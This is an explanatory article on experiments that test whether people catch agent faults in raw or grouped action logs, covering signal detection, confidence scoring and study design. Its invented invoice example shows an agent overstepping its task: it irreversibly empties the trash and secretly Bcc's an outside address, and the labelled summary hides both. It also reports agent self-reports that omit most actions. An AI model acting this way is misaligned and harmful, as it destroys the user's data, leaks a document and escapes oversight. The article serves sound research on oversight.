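# Testing whether people understand grouped or raw logs of AI agent actions

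## Raw logs, grouped logs and what it means to understand them

A computer-use agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by operating a browser, a desktop or a command line. The software around it keeps a raw log, an unprocessed record of every action the agent executed, in order. Raw logs are long and hard to read, so many interfaces show a grouped log instead. A grouped log gathers the actions into a few steps and gives each step an intent label, a short phrase such as "Email the invoice" that names the step's purpose.

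User studies of these displays test what people understand by having them read the log of a run and then answer questions about what the agent did, describe the state of the computer afterwards, or judge whether the agent made a mistake. This matters for oversight because someone who hands a task to an agent and comes back later often has little besides the log to judge the work by. Grouping might help that person catch problems, or it might mainly make them more confident without improving their judgement.

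### What an agent records

Most computer-use agents run in the same loop. The model receives a task and returns one or more actions, and a program executes them in order and sends back an updated screenshot. OpenAI's developer guide *Computer use* describes a loop that repeats until the model returns no further actions.

Each action is tiny. *Computer use tool*, Anthropic's guide for the Claude models, describes a set of 17 tools with names like `left_click`, `type` and `screenshot`. A call to `left_click` contains a pair of screen coordinates, and the program can reply with just "OK". The log then shows that the agent clicked at, say, (512, 742), but the reader needs the screenshot to know what was there.

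Logs can also include timestamps, costs, the agent's written reasoning and the permissions it held, alongside the inputs and results of each action. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) list these in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, a review of 90 studies, and warn that detailed logs do not necessarily provide sufficient evidence. For example, a log that gives the price of every model call but doesn't record what was under the pointer would not help someone find out which button the agent pressed.

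### From actions to labelled steps

Some compression is hard to avoid because agent runs can be long. In *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), a benchmark that evaluates agents on desktop tasks step by step, runs averaged 55.1 steps and the longest had 149. The benchmark divides each task's goal into an average of 9.2 subgoals, so if an interface showed one line per subgoal, each line would cover about six actions.

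Software that builds such an interface has to decide where each step begins and ends, and then name it. *Inducing Task Models from Computer-Use Traces* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes one method. A model that reads both images and text compares the screenshots before and after each event and identifies what changed, so that `click(1900.8, 29.5)` becomes "bring the Codex app to the foreground". A language model then groups consecutive events into "semantic actions", each of which produces one meaningful change in a file or document. It groups these in turn into "activities", each explained by a single local objective, such as "Submit a UI change request".

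*MUSE* (Chen, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for overseeing a data science agent. The agent emits a marker each time it finishes a stage, and the tool splits the log at these markers, so the model does not have to guess where the boundaries are. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studies Magentic-UI, a Microsoft interface in which the steps are those of the agent's plan and readers can collapse them.

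The labels in a grouped log can come from a separate model or from the agent itself. *Act2Intention* (2026) has a language model read descriptions of actions on a phone, group them and name each group with a verb and an object, as in "Modify system settings". The prompt tells the model to avoid the exact wording of the descriptions. According to Google's *Computer use*, Gemini 3.x models return a stated intent with each action. The source of the labels matters for oversight because an agent that has misread its task will state intentions that fit the misreading, and labels built from them will look coherent. A second model working from screenshots gives an outside account of the run, though it can also be mistaken.

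Some folded lines don't show the purpose of the agent's actions. According to Anthropic's *Interactive mode*, its coding agent Claude Code collapses calls to certain outside services into a line like "Called slack 3 times". This gives only the number of calls, so a reader cannot tell what the agent posted or to whom.

### The invoice run

Suppose Sam asks an agent to tidy his invoices folder and email March's invoice to Dana, his accountant. The agent uses the command line for the files and a webmail page for the message. The raw log below shows the result of each action on the right.

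```
 1  bash        ls ~/Invoices                                   14 files
 2  bash        gio trash ~/Invoices/invoice-2026-02-copy.pdf   OK
 3  bash        gio trash --empty                               OK
 4  bash        mkdir ~/Invoices/2025                           OK
 5  bash        mv ~/Invoices/invoice-2025-*.pdf ~/Invoices/2025/   OK
 6  left_click  [92, 168]                                       OK
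 7  type        dana@harlow-accounts.example                    OK
 8  key         ctrl+shift+b                                    OK
 9  type        records@quickledger.example                     OK
10  left_click  [640, 702]                                      OK
11  type        /home/sam/Invoices/invoice-2026-03.pdf [Enter]  OK
12  left_click  [548, 702]                                      OK
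```

Two of these actions go beyond the request. Line 3 empties the trash folder, which permanently deletes the duplicate invoice and anything else Sam had thrown away. Lines 8 and 9 use Ctrl+Shift+B, the webmail shortcut that opens the Bcc field, to add a stranger as a blind-copy recipient, so Dana will not see that someone else received the invoice.

The grouped log of the same run has three steps:

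1. Remove duplicate invoices
2. Sort invoices by year
3. Email the invoice

All three labels are true. The agent removed a duplicate, moved last year's invoices into a separate folder, and emailed the invoice. But the labels don't show that it also emptied the trash or that the email had a second recipient.

### Four displays that studies tend to mix

The twelve lines are the raw log in the strict sense, but researchers use the term loosely. Participants in Chen and colleagues' raw-log condition saw code edits, the agent's reasoning, intermediate plans, tool calls and runtime messages. The baseline in *From Watching to Steering* (2026) is the ordinary terminal screen of OpenCode, a coding tool. When a display beats "raw logs" in an experiment, it has beaten only the particular screen used there, and the next experiment may use quite a different one.

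The three labels alone are a grouped log without detail. If Sam can click "Email the invoice" and see lines 6 to 12, he has an expandable log. *InconLens* (2026), a tool for diagnosing AI agent systems, was designed in consultation with experts who wanted this arrangement. They valued summaries but insisted on access to the original records, and one asked to zoom from a summary through individual messages down to the logs. Expandable logs are awkward to study because readers partly decide what they see. Someone who never opens a step has in effect read a grouped log without detail, and an experimenter who doesn't record clicks can't tell which display a participant used.

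When the agent finishes, it also writes a report about its own work. Sam's agent might write, "Your invoices folder is tidy and March's invoice is on its way to Dana." This self-report resembles a grouped log in length and tone, but Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, point out that the agent composes the report while the software around it records the log. In the coding sessions they analysed, a report referred to about one action in eleven. A self-report can leave out an action altogether, whereas a complete grouped log places every action under some step, even if the reader cannot see the action.

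Real products combine all of these. Claude Code has a full transcript, tool results that open with a click, and a "focus" view. Anthropic says the focus view shows only the last prompt, a one-line summary of tool calls with the size of the edits, and the final response. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues use the word "trace" for everything an interface shows about a run, including the plan, the actions, the summaries and the screenshots. An experiment that compares two traces in this broad sense may change several of these parts at once, which would make any difference in results weak evidence about the effect of grouping.

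### Four abilities

"Understanding the log" can also mean several things. The simplest is recalling what the agent did. Researchers test this with comprehension questions, which ask for facts such as "How many addresses did the agent enter in the email?", and score the answers against the raw log. A patient reader of the twelve lines can answer "two", but someone who sees only the three labels can't know and would probably guess one.

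Remembering a log is not enough to predict the resulting state. A reader may remember line 3 word for word and still expect to find the duplicate invoice in the trash. Another may understand that the duplicate is gone but not realize that the tax form Sam threw away last week is gone too. The log doesn't list what was in the trash, so the prediction depends on knowing how a trash folder works. A reader can also predict the state correctly without being able to recall the actions. From the label "Sort invoices by year", they can tell that last year's invoices are in a separate folder without knowing which command moved them.

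To notice a fault, a reader has to compare what the agent did with what the user wanted. A reader may recall both addresses and correctly predict that a copy of the invoice now sits in a mailbox at quickledger.example, yet see nothing wrong because the address looks like an accountant's filing service. Another reader, who has never heard of the Bcc shortcut, may flag the same unfamiliar address at once. The blind copy is the clearer fault in the invoice run because nobody asked for it, whereas some people would regard emptying the trash as part of tidying up. The test writer has to decide beforehand which acts count as faults, and a participant who disagrees about the trash will wrongly appear inattentive.

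The last ability is calibration, or knowing how sure to be. It is the degree to which readers are more confident when they are right than when they are wrong. Suppose two people see only the three labels and both accept the run. One is certain. The other notes that the labels do not show who received the email and puts the chance that all is well at 60 percent. Neither has noticed a fault, but only the second is likely to check the sent-mail folder.

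In *The illusion of knowing*, Glenberg, Wilkinson and Epstein (1982) asked readers to look for contradictions in texts where adjacent sentences contradicted each other. Some readers missed the contradiction and still rated their comprehension as high. The experiment used ordinary prose, so it can't be used to estimate how often this happens with agent logs. But it shows that a reader's sense of having understood is a poor substitute for a test of whether they found the fault.

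### Why grouping might help, and why it might not

The argument for grouping starts with users' limited attention. In a Hacker News discussion in February 2026, bcherny, a member of the Claude Code team, defended a change that had condensed the product's default output. He wrote that agents now run for minutes, hours or days at a time, and that users do not want to "drown in a sea of log output" to find the tool calls and edits that matter to them. He proposed showing the most relevant information first and keeping the rest easy to access.

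Grouping may also give readers an outline that a flat list lacks. Chen and colleagues studied seven data scientists before building their tool, and one complained of so much unexplained code that he could not tell whether the system was cleaning data or training a model. *Atlas* (2026), a study of how researchers make sense of long agent runs, adds that readers of a linear log may have to move back and forth between distant entries to compare two findings, keeping the details in mind as they do.

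Some experimental support comes from psychology. Gold, Zacks and Flores (2017), in *Effects of cues to event segmentation on subsequent memory*, showed people films of everyday activities such as making breakfast. In some versions, a bell, a brief slowing of the film and an arrow marked the points where one part of the activity ended and the next began, and a short summary afterwards reviewed those points. People who watched these versions remembered the activity better than those who watched the unedited film. Cues in the middle of events also helped, though less, which suggests that even a clumsy division is better than none. But the benefit was greatest for the marked boundaries, so grouping may help less with the blind copy in Sam's run, which sits in the middle of a step. The researchers also tested memory and did not ask anyone to find a mistake.

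Grouping may also help readers notice mistakes, because a label gives them a standard to check each action against. A command that empties the trash looks out of place under the heading "Remove duplicate invoices", perhaps more so than it does as the third of twelve lines in a raw log. This works only if readers can see the actions, so it supports using expandable logs rather than labels alone.

The argument against grouping is that a label names the purpose of a group of actions, and a fault is often an action that does not serve that purpose. Whoever writes the label looks for the phrase that best explains the whole group, and that phrase is least likely to cover the action that doesn't fit. Jiang and colleagues deliberately word their goals to leave out the method, writing "provision reviewer accounts" instead of "set up each account and verify its sign-in". That is sensible for describing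 a task in general terms, but the shorter phrase would fit just as well if an agent set up the accounts and skipped the verification.

The loss may also be largest when the agent is in trouble. In *OSWorld-Pro*, the agent took an average of 6.2 steps on subgoals it completed and 18.8 on infeasible subgoals it attempted. The benchmark defined these subgoals, and no interface displayed them as labels. An interface that did would hide about three times as many actions under the label for an infeasible subgoal as under the label for a completed one, though the two labels would look much the same.

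Several programmers who replied to bcherny made the objection from experience. One had often noticed from the names of the files the agent was reading that it needed more context, and had interrupted it. Another asked what useful information there was in "Read 4 files". These were people annoyed enough to comment, and they wanted to steer a coding agent while it ran, not check a finished run. Still, they had been using the missing details to spot errors.

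Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues accept that a list detailed enough to reveal errors is overwhelmingly verbose, and that a summary of the overall process can hide errors of execution. The two expectations don't conflict on every ability. Sam might remember the outline of the run better from three labels than from twelve lines, predict the layout of his folders just as well, and miss the second recipient entirely. The expectations conflict over whether people notice faults in an expandable log. The evidence is one click away, but readers need a reason to click, and the label "Email the invoice" doesn't give Sam one.

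## How to compare the two kinds of log fairly

An experiment can show whether Sam is more likely to catch the blind copy in one format than in the other. A researcher gives some people the twelve raw lines and others the three labels, asks everyone whether the agent did what Sam wanted, and counts the objections. The researcher can safely attribute a difference in objections to the format only if nothing else differed between the groups. In published studies of agent logs, the groups often differed in other ways too.

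### The same runs in every format

The researcher starts with a set of finished runs and produces every format of each run from the same raw log. The task description and the agent's closing message stay the same in each version. The experiment in *From Watching to Steering* did this with ten runs from real coding sessions. Each run had one version in OpenCode's terminal screen and another in the new visual display.

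When each format is tested on different runs, an easy run can make a poor format look good. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested three ways to summarize a run in an exploratory study, using different tasks for each. Participants recognized 39 percent of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's process and 65 percent with a checklist of the task's requirements, but the researchers warn that they did not balance the tasks. Differences between tasks alone can produce a larger gap. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people programmed with a coding agent that sometimes left a hidden defect in its code. Although the interface stayed the same, the share of participants who fixed the defect ranged from 8 percent on one task to 75 percent on another.

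Some of the runs must be sound, or a participant could get a perfect score by flagging every run without reading the logs. Researchers who plant faults have to decide how often they should appear. An even split between sound and faulty runs makes the counting simple, although real faults are rarer. Participants should also say what they think went wrong, because they may flag a faulty run for the wrong reason. For example, someone might flag the invoice run because they dislike the new folder for 2025, without noticing the blind copy.

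### Separating organization, hiding and labels

Unlike a raw log, a labels-only grouped log both organizes the actions and hides them. If people miss the blind copy when they see only "Email the invoice", the experiment shows that they can't spot what isn't on the screen. An expandable log contains every fact in the raw log, so comparing those two formats shows the effect of grouping. Comparing the expandable log with the labels-only log shows what readers gain from being able to open a step. A study therefore needs all three formats. The steps of the expandable log should start closed, and the software should record which ones each reader opens.

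In an experiment on approval prompts, *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse actions that an agent proposed. Each person used one of four interfaces and judged six harmful requests and six sound ones. With a short description of the next action, people approved 55 percent of the harmful requests. Adding the exact details of the action reduced this to 43 percent, and adding the user's original instructions and a full chronological log reduced it to 33 percent. The last interface contained the same facts as the log but arranged them around the consequence of the action, and people using it approved 24 percent. Comparing only the plainest and most elaborate interfaces would have made the whole improvement look like an effect of the arrangement, when nearly three quarters of it came from giving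 people more information.

That interface showed what an action would do, such as send a file built from confidential rows, whereas an intent label describes what the agent was trying to do. The result is therefore weak evidence about intent labels, but comparing the log with the rearranged log is a good model for testing them.

Researchers need to vary the accuracy of the labels separately from the grouping. If a model writes the labels and gets some wrong, and readers miss more faults in the grouped log, the researchers can't tell whether the grouping or the wrong labels misled them. Perfect labels would make grouping look better than it will be in a product. In the controlled study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, the researchers wrote the annotations by hand but followed the agent's own account, so if the agent wrongly reported meeting a requirement, the interface marked it as met.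 That is realistic, but someone who missed an error there may have done so because of a false check mark rather than the layout.

The cleaner method is to keep the boundaries between steps fixed and write two sets of labels, one accurate and one inaccurate. For the invoice run, "Email the invoice" is accurate but incomplete, and "Email the invoice to Dana only" is false. Each run then has five versions: the raw log, which has no labels, the grouped log with accurate or inaccurate labels, and the expandable log with accurate or inaccurate labels. Runs without faults need inaccurate labels too, such as "Delete old invoices" for a step that only moved them. If false labels appeared only on faulty runs, participants could learn to treat an odd label as a sign of a fault without understanding the actions.

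### Who reads what, and in which order

No participant should see the same run twice. A reader who has found the blind copy in the raw log will go looking for it under "Email the invoice", and a catch in the grouped log will then mean very little. But comparing formats within the same person is useful, since some people are simply more careful than others. The usual solution is to rotate the formats across participants. With twelve runs and three formats, the plan might begin like this:

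| | Runs 1–4 | Runs 5–8 | Runs 9–12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | raw | grouped | expandable |
| Group B | grouped | expandable | raw |
| Group C | expandable | raw | grouped |

Everyone reads twelve different runs, every run appears in every format, and each format comes early, in the middle and late equally often. But whenever the grouped log isn't the first format, it comes straight after the raw log, so readers have just learned what kinds of actions its headlines leave out. Adding three more groups that read the formats in reverse order corrects this.

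*AgentGUI* (2026), which tests an interface for following long agent runs, shows that even a very small study can use such a rotation. Its eight participants used both the new interface and an existing one, half of them starting with each, and two people read every run in each interface. In *Graphectory Viewer* (Jyu, Liu and Jabbarvand, 2026), however, all five participants searched a set of runs first with a command-line viewer and then with the researchers' own graphical viewer. Correct answers rose from 2 of 25 to 21 of 25. Practice alone is unlikely to explain that increase, but how much it contributed is unknown. The researchers acknowledge this problem. They also acknowledge that their tasks, such as finding a run with a command repeated at least 20 times, may favor a visual display.

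Earlier runs can also affect how people judge later ones. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, some tasks had a defect that made the visible checks fail, and others had a hidden defect that passed them. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The numbers are small, but they suggest that an obvious failure makes people more alert for a short time. Participants also saw their results halfway through, and they caught 18 of 35 hidden defects afterwards, compared with 10 of 36 before. An experimenter comparing formats should shuffle sound and faulty runs within each block and withhold the scores until the end.

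Rotation evens out such carry-over only if the effect is the same in both directions. It might not be if, for example, reading raw logs makes people suspicious of labels but reading labels doesn't change how they read raw logs. The researcher can check by analyzing only the first block, before anyone has seen another format. This discards two thirds of the data, so it works better as a check than as the main analysis.

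### Hits, false alarms and the threshold for flagging

The researcher can sort participants' verdicts into four kinds. Flagging a faulty run is a hit, and accepting it is a miss. Flagging a sound run is a false alarm, and accepting it is a correct acceptance. The hit rate H is the share of faulty runs participants flag, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of sound runs they flag.

Both rates depend on how well readers can tell the runs apart and on how willing they are to complain. Signal detection theory, which psychologists first used to study how people perceive faint signals, separates the two. It assumes that each run leaves the reader with a certain amount of suspicion, that faulty runs arouse more of it on average, and that the reader flags a run when the suspicion passes some threshold. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the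 formulas:

```
d′ = z(H) − z(F)
c  = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2
```

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Sensitivity, d′, is the difference between readers' average suspicion of faulty runs and of sound runs, measured in standard deviations. A d′ of 0 means readers can't tell faulty runs from sound ones. The response criterion, c, is the position of the threshold, which is 0 when readers lean neither way, positive when they are reluctant to flag runs and negative when they flag them freely.

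Here is an invented result with 20 judgements of faulty runs and 20 of sound runs in each format:

| | Raw log | Grouped log |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 12 of 20 | 9 of 20 |
| Misses | 8 | 11 |
| False alarms | 4 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| Accuracy | 70% | 70% |
| d′ | 1.10 | 1.52 |
| c | 0.29 | 0.89 |

For the raw log, z(0.60) is 0.25 and z(0.20) is −0.84, which gives a d′ of 1.10 after rounding. For the grouped log, z(0.45) is −0.13 and z(0.05) is −1.64, which gives 1.52. A researcher could truthfully report that the formats are equally accurate, that grouping improves sensitivity, or that grouping makes people miss more faults. Researchers therefore have to choose the main measure before collecting data.

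The hit rate shows a designer how many faults will get past the user, and the false-alarm rate shows how often the user will waste time checking good work. The grouped log's higher d′ suggests that it gives people a better basis for judgement than they are using. If its readers flagged sound runs as often as readers of the raw log do, the model predicts that they would catch about 15 of the 20 faults. The designer might then keep the display and change the instructions, perhaps by asking users to mark anything doubtful before they decide. According to Stanislaw and Todorov, radiologists learned a similar method, in which they go through all their images with a low threshold first and then re-examine the positive ones with a high threshold.

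An interface can shift the threshold, meaning how much evidence people need before they say yes, without changing sensitivity (d′). In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) had 290 people judge whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme, with different kinds of AI help. Overall accuracy and d′ did not differ significantly between the kinds of help, but people who received a recommendation needed less evidence to say that the theme was there. Participants with more relevant knowledge had a higher d′, but their thresholds were no different. An intent label is somewhat like a recommendation because it gives readers an interpretation of the actions before they have looked at them. It could plausibly raise the amount of evidence people want before they call something a fault, but an experiment with word puzzles can't establish that.

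Both d′ and c can also change at once. In the comparison by Hossain and colleagues, people refused 81 of 120 harmful requests with the chronological log and 91 with the rearranged one, while refusals of sound requests rose from 15 of 120 to 17. These counts give a d′ of about 1.60 for the chronological log and 1.77 for the rearranged one, and c drops from 0.35 to 0.19. Some of the additional correct refusals therefore seem to come from a greater readiness to refuse.

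### Why a better d′ can still mean more harm

Users act on the threshold they actually have, even if better instructions might have improved their results. In the invented example, readers of the grouped log let 11 faulty runs through, and readers of the raw log let 8 through. The same problem appears in the controlled study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues. Its counts imply that participants using the standard trace and the new interface caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each. False alarms fell from 2 to 0 with the new interface, so accuracy rose from 73 to 77 percent. By the correction described below, d′ rose from about 1.4 to 2.2, although participants caught no more errors.

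Whether it is worth accepting more misses to get fewer false alarms depends on how much harm each does and how common faults are. In the invented example, readers of the raw log catch an extra 15 percent of faulty runs and wrongly flag an extra 15 percent of sound ones. If half of all runs are faulty, the raw log is better whenever a miss does more harm than a false alarm. If one run in twenty is faulty, there are 19 sound runs for each faulty one, so a miss has to do more than 19 times as much harm for the raw log to be better. Missing the blind copy is probably that much worse, since Sam can't take the email back and a false alarm only takes him a minute to check in his sent-mail folder, but missing a PDF in the wrong folder is not.

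d′ is also very unstable in small samples. One more false alarm in the grouped condition would lower it from 1.52 to 1.16, almost level with the raw log. With no false alarms, d′ can't be calculated because z(0) is minus infinity. A common remedy is to add 0.5 each to the number of hits and the number of false alarms, and 1 each to the number of faulty runs and the number of sound runs. In the table above, this narrows the gap in d′ between the two logs from 0.42 to about 0.31. Stanislaw and Todorov add that d′ is independent of the threshold only if suspicion varies equally for faulty and sound runs, an assumption that can't be tested with yes-or-no answers. One reason to ask people how sure they are is that graded answers make this test possible.

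### Scoring confidence

After each verdict, the participant should state the probability that it is correct. The simplest measure of calibration is the difference between average confidence in right answers and in wrong ones. Suppose readers of the raw log give 75 percent when they are right and 60 percent when they are wrong, while readers of the grouped log give 90 and 85 percent. Both groups are right 70 percent of the time, but a researcher can learn more about where the mistakes are from the raw-log readers' doubts than from those of the grouped-log readers, which reveal very little.

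The Brier score combines this difference with the overall level of confidence. It is the average squared distance between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. In this example, readers of the raw log score 0.15 and readers of the grouped log score 0.22. Someone who wrote "70 percent" after every verdict would score 0.21, slightly better than the grouped-log readers did with their own ratings.

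Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, distinguish bias, a general tendency to feel sure, from sensitivity, the ability to tell one's right answers from one's wrong ones. A standard measure of sensitivity is how often a randomly picked right answer received more confidence than a randomly picked wrong one. A score of 0.5 means that confidence doesn't help tell right answers from wrong ones. Fleming and Lau also point out that a single rating can't separate bias from sensitivity, so asking participants at the end how well they understood the logs can't replace asking after each run.

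Comparing people's confidence when they are right and when they are wrong can be informative even in a small study. In the averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report on a 7-point scale, people using the standard trace were about 1.2 points more confident when they were right than when they were wrong. With the new interface, they were about 0.3 points more confident when they were wrong. This reversal isn't visible in the overall average, which rose from 4.2 to 4.6. Both differences are rough estimates because each condition had only 11 to 13 wrong verdicts.

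Accuracy complicates all such comparisons because people can more easily tell when they are right on an easy task. Rahnev (2025) tested 17 measures in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* and found that many depended strongly on task performance and none was perfect. When two formats differ in accuracy, researchers should report confidence separately for hits, misses, false alarms and correct acceptances. Confidence in misses deserves particular attention because a miss means someone accepted bad work.

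### What to do about time

Reading time should be reported alongside the hit rate, because a format could look efficient only because it encourages people to stop before they find the faults. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it, partly because people who catch a defect then have to fix it. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, the rearranged log did better on both measures. Participants took a median of 33 seconds to decide, against 39 with the chronological log, and refused somewhat more harmful requests.

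Researchers often, and reasonably, analyze time only for correct answers. But if one format leads to correct answers mainly on easy runs, this compares the formats on different mixtures of runs. *HANSEL* (2026), a study of an interface for checking the answers of web agents, reports times both for correct answers and for all answers. After adjustment for the task and the participant, people were 43 seconds faster with the new interface on correct answers and 45 seconds faster on all answers, so excluding incorrect answers made little difference.

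A time limit changes what a study measures. Jyu and colleagues gave people ten minutes for five searches, and nobody finished with the command-line viewer, so the study can't show how well they would have done with more time. A limit makes sense if it matches real use, since few people will spend half an hour on the log of a routine errand. It is probably best to let one set of participants read for as long as they like and give another set a fixed time. Timing should stop when participants give their verdict, before they answer questions about confidence and reasons.

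### How many judgements are enough

The invented example is far too small to settle anything. Twelve hits against nine could easily be chance, and the difference of 0.42 in d′ has a standard error of about 0.70. A more useful study might ask whether a new format raises the hit rate from 60 to 75 percent. Researchers usually want an 80 percent chance of detecting such a difference if it exists (80 percent power), while accepting a 5 percent chance of a false positive if it doesn't. The number of judgements n in each condition is then

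```
n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²
```

where p₁ is 0.60, p₂ is 0.75 and p̄ is their average, 0.675. The top line comes to about 3.42 and the bottom to 0.0225, so n is about 152. These are judgements of faulty runs only. With equal numbers of sound runs, each condition needs 304 judgements in all.

The formula also assumes that judgements are independent, but those from the same person are usually correlated, because a careful reader tends to be careful every time. If each person uses one format and judges m faulty runs, the researcher should multiply n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where ρ is the correlation between two judgements by the same person. With ten faulty runs each and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 2.8, so the study needs about 426 judgements per condition, or 43 people instead of 16. Rotating the formats reduces the number of people needed,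 because comparing each person's results across formats, as *AgentGUI* does, cancels out that person's general carefulness.

More people can't make up for too few runs. If 43 people all read the same ten faulty runs, we may learn a good deal about those ten but little about the next one, especially when faults vary in difficulty as much as they did in the coding tasks above. Hossain and colleagues used a statistical model that allows for differences between participants and between scenarios, and they warn that treating their 960 decisions as independent would overstate the precision. They estimated that harmful approvals were 7.9 percentage points lower with the rearranged log than with the chronological one, with a 95 percent interval from a drop of 19.7 to a rise of 3.8. By the formula above, detecting a difference of the size they observed would take about 458 independent judgements of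 harmful requests per interface, and they had 120.

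## Experiments that ask factual questions about a run

Researchers used comprehension questions to test displays of ordinary software long before they studied agents. *GazePrinter* (2026) describes an experiment in which Cornelissen and colleagues gave 34 programmers comprehension tasks about a large Java program. Those with a tool that visualized the program's execution finished faster and got more answers right. In recent quizzes about agent runs, people usually do better with a structured display too, but how much better depends heavily on the questions and on what else the display changes.

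### Writing and scoring the questions

Most questions ask what the agent did, in what order, where the time went, which files resulted, or where an error arose and what caused it. Here are three for the invoice run, with the answer that each format gives:

| Question | Raw log | Three labels |
|---|---|---|
| Did the agent tidy the folder before or after it sent the email? | Before | Before |
| Why did the agent remove an invoice? | Probably because it was a duplicate, since its name ends in "copy" | It was a duplicate |
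| Which addresses did the agent enter in the email? | Dana's and records@quickledger.example | No answer |

The question about the removed invoice favors the grouped log, because the label "Remove duplicate invoices" contains the answer. The question about addresses can't be answered without the actions. A researcher could therefore make either format score better by writing more questions of one kind. Readers can't tell from either format how long the email took, because this log has no timestamps.

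Small changes in a question's wording also affect the answers. People asked "To which address did the agent send the invoice?" may stop at Dana's, while "Who received a blind copy?" reveals that somebody did. Multiple-choice options can give away just as much, since a list that includes the quickledger address shows the reader what to search for. Including "the log doesn't show this" as an option helps distinguish readers of the three labels who understand the display's limits from those who confidently answer "only Dana's".

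Multiple-choice answers are easy to score. Free answers show more of what the reader understood, but someone has to grade them. *AgentStepper* (2026), which tests a debugger for coding agents, used a model answer for each of 14 questions, awarded up to five points for detail, and weighted the questions equally in the total. In *ReTrace* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025), two people graded participants' summaries without knowing which display each participant had used. Even plain factual questions can be flawed. After its experiment, *AgentGUI* removed one question that turned out to have no correct answer and accepted a second interpretation of two others.

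Researchers who study how people read program code have argued about such tests for decades. *40 Years of Designing Code Comprehension Experiments* (2022) finds no consensus on the best tasks but considers some unsuitable, such as asking people to recite code line by line. *Considerations and Pitfalls in Controlled Experiments on Code Comprehension* (2021) warns against tasks that people can do mechanically without understanding. Many questions about agent logs have this problem. One question in *AgentStepper* was which Python packages the agent installed, which someone could answer by searching for the install command.

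### The VibeTrace experiment

*From Watching to Steering* introduces VibeTrace, a visual display for the coding agent OpenCode. To test it, the researchers took ten excerpts from real coding sessions and wrote one multiple-choice question for each, about what the agent was doing, where an error arose or what had caused it. Twenty people with experience of coding agents answered all ten questions online, each using VibeTrace for five and OpenCode's terminal log for the other five. Half the participants saw each excerpt in VibeTrace, and the other half saw it in the terminal log.

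Participants answered 95.0 percent of the questions correctly with VibeTrace and 76.0 percent with the terminal log. They took an average of 44.0 seconds per question with VibeTrace and 99.7 seconds with the log. Both differences were statistically significant (p < 0.01 for accuracy and p < 0.001 for time).

That is a large improvement, since wrong answers fell from about one in four to one in twenty, and the gain did not come from spending more time. Guessing may hide part of the improvement. For example, if every question had four options, people would get about these scores by knowing 93 percent of the answers in one format and 68 percent in the other, and guessing the rest. But there were only ten questions, and another ten might favor VibeTrace less.

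The display groups a run in two ways. Each request from the user has its own tab, and within the tab the run is divided into cards, one for each subtask or piece of work that the agent handed to a helper agent. But VibeTrace also adds a good deal that has nothing to do with grouping:

- Inside each card, the actions form a branching diagram whose arrows show which action led to which.
- Icons distinguish actions such as reading a file and running a command, and the size and opacity of each symbol show how long the action took and how much text the model processed.
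- Failed actions are red.
- Clicking an action opens the matching part of the conversation in a linked panel.
- Each card gives totals for time, cost and calls to the model.

The experiment compared this whole package with a terminal screen, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the cards. The red symbols alone might be enough to answer a question about where an error arose. Testing the cards without the colors, or a terminal log with failed commands in red, would have helped separate the effect of the cards from that of the colors.

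The colors also limit what the result implies about oversight. VibeTrace marks failed actions in red, but all twelve actions in Sam's run succeeded, so nothing in its diagram would be red. VibeTrace can also mark errors that do no harm to the rest of a run, such as a search tool's rate limit, which was one of three errors it marked in one participant's own project.

### The AgentGUI experiment

The *AgentGUI* experiment used more questions about fewer runs. The researchers chose two runs from each of two research tasks, in which an agent trained an image classifier or improved a prompt for medical exam questions. They wrote 14 or 15 questions per run, with two or three each on the agent's overall activity, how it spent its time, the files it produced, its terminal commands and debugging the run. Eight people each answered questions about one run in AgentGUI and another in the Hermes Dashboard,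 the agent's own viewer.

The comparison is fairer than the VibeTrace one in that both interfaces gave access to the same five categories of information: messages, tool calls and their results, timing, files and terminal output. Participants also had five minutes to explore each interface, and the quiz included directions to the relevant information.

Accuracy was 93 percent with AgentGUI and 80 percent with the dashboard (p = 0.031). One participant scored only 50 percent with the dashboard, which accounts for some of the gap, since the other seven averaged about 84 percent. The time per question fell 38 percent, from 145 to 90 seconds (p = 0.023).

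Participants were faster on average on all five types of question, but the difference was statistically significant for only two. They saved 59 seconds on questions about time (p = 0.008) and 74 seconds on questions about output files (p = 0.023). Accuracy was not significantly worse for any type.

The p-value of 0.008 for the time questions implies that all eight participants answered them faster with AgentGUI. The test took each participant's difference between the two interfaces and calculated the average under all 256 possible combinations of plus and minus signs. The p-value is the share of combinations that give an average at least as far from zero as the real one. With eight people, the lowest possible p-value is 2 in 256, or 0.008, which occurs only if everyone's difference has the same sign. The result for output files is less secure, because testing five types of question gives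 five chances of a false positive, and a common correction would require a p-value below 0.01.

The gain on time questions has a simple explanation. AgentGUI charts how long the agent spent on each activity, whereas the dashboard shows only message timestamps, so its users had to calculate the durations themselves. The chart helps anyone who wants to know how the agent spent its time, but the result is little evidence that AgentGUI would help the same person find a mistake. The debugging questions, which come closest to testing that, showed no clear difference, though with only two or three per run, the study could easily have missed a real difference.

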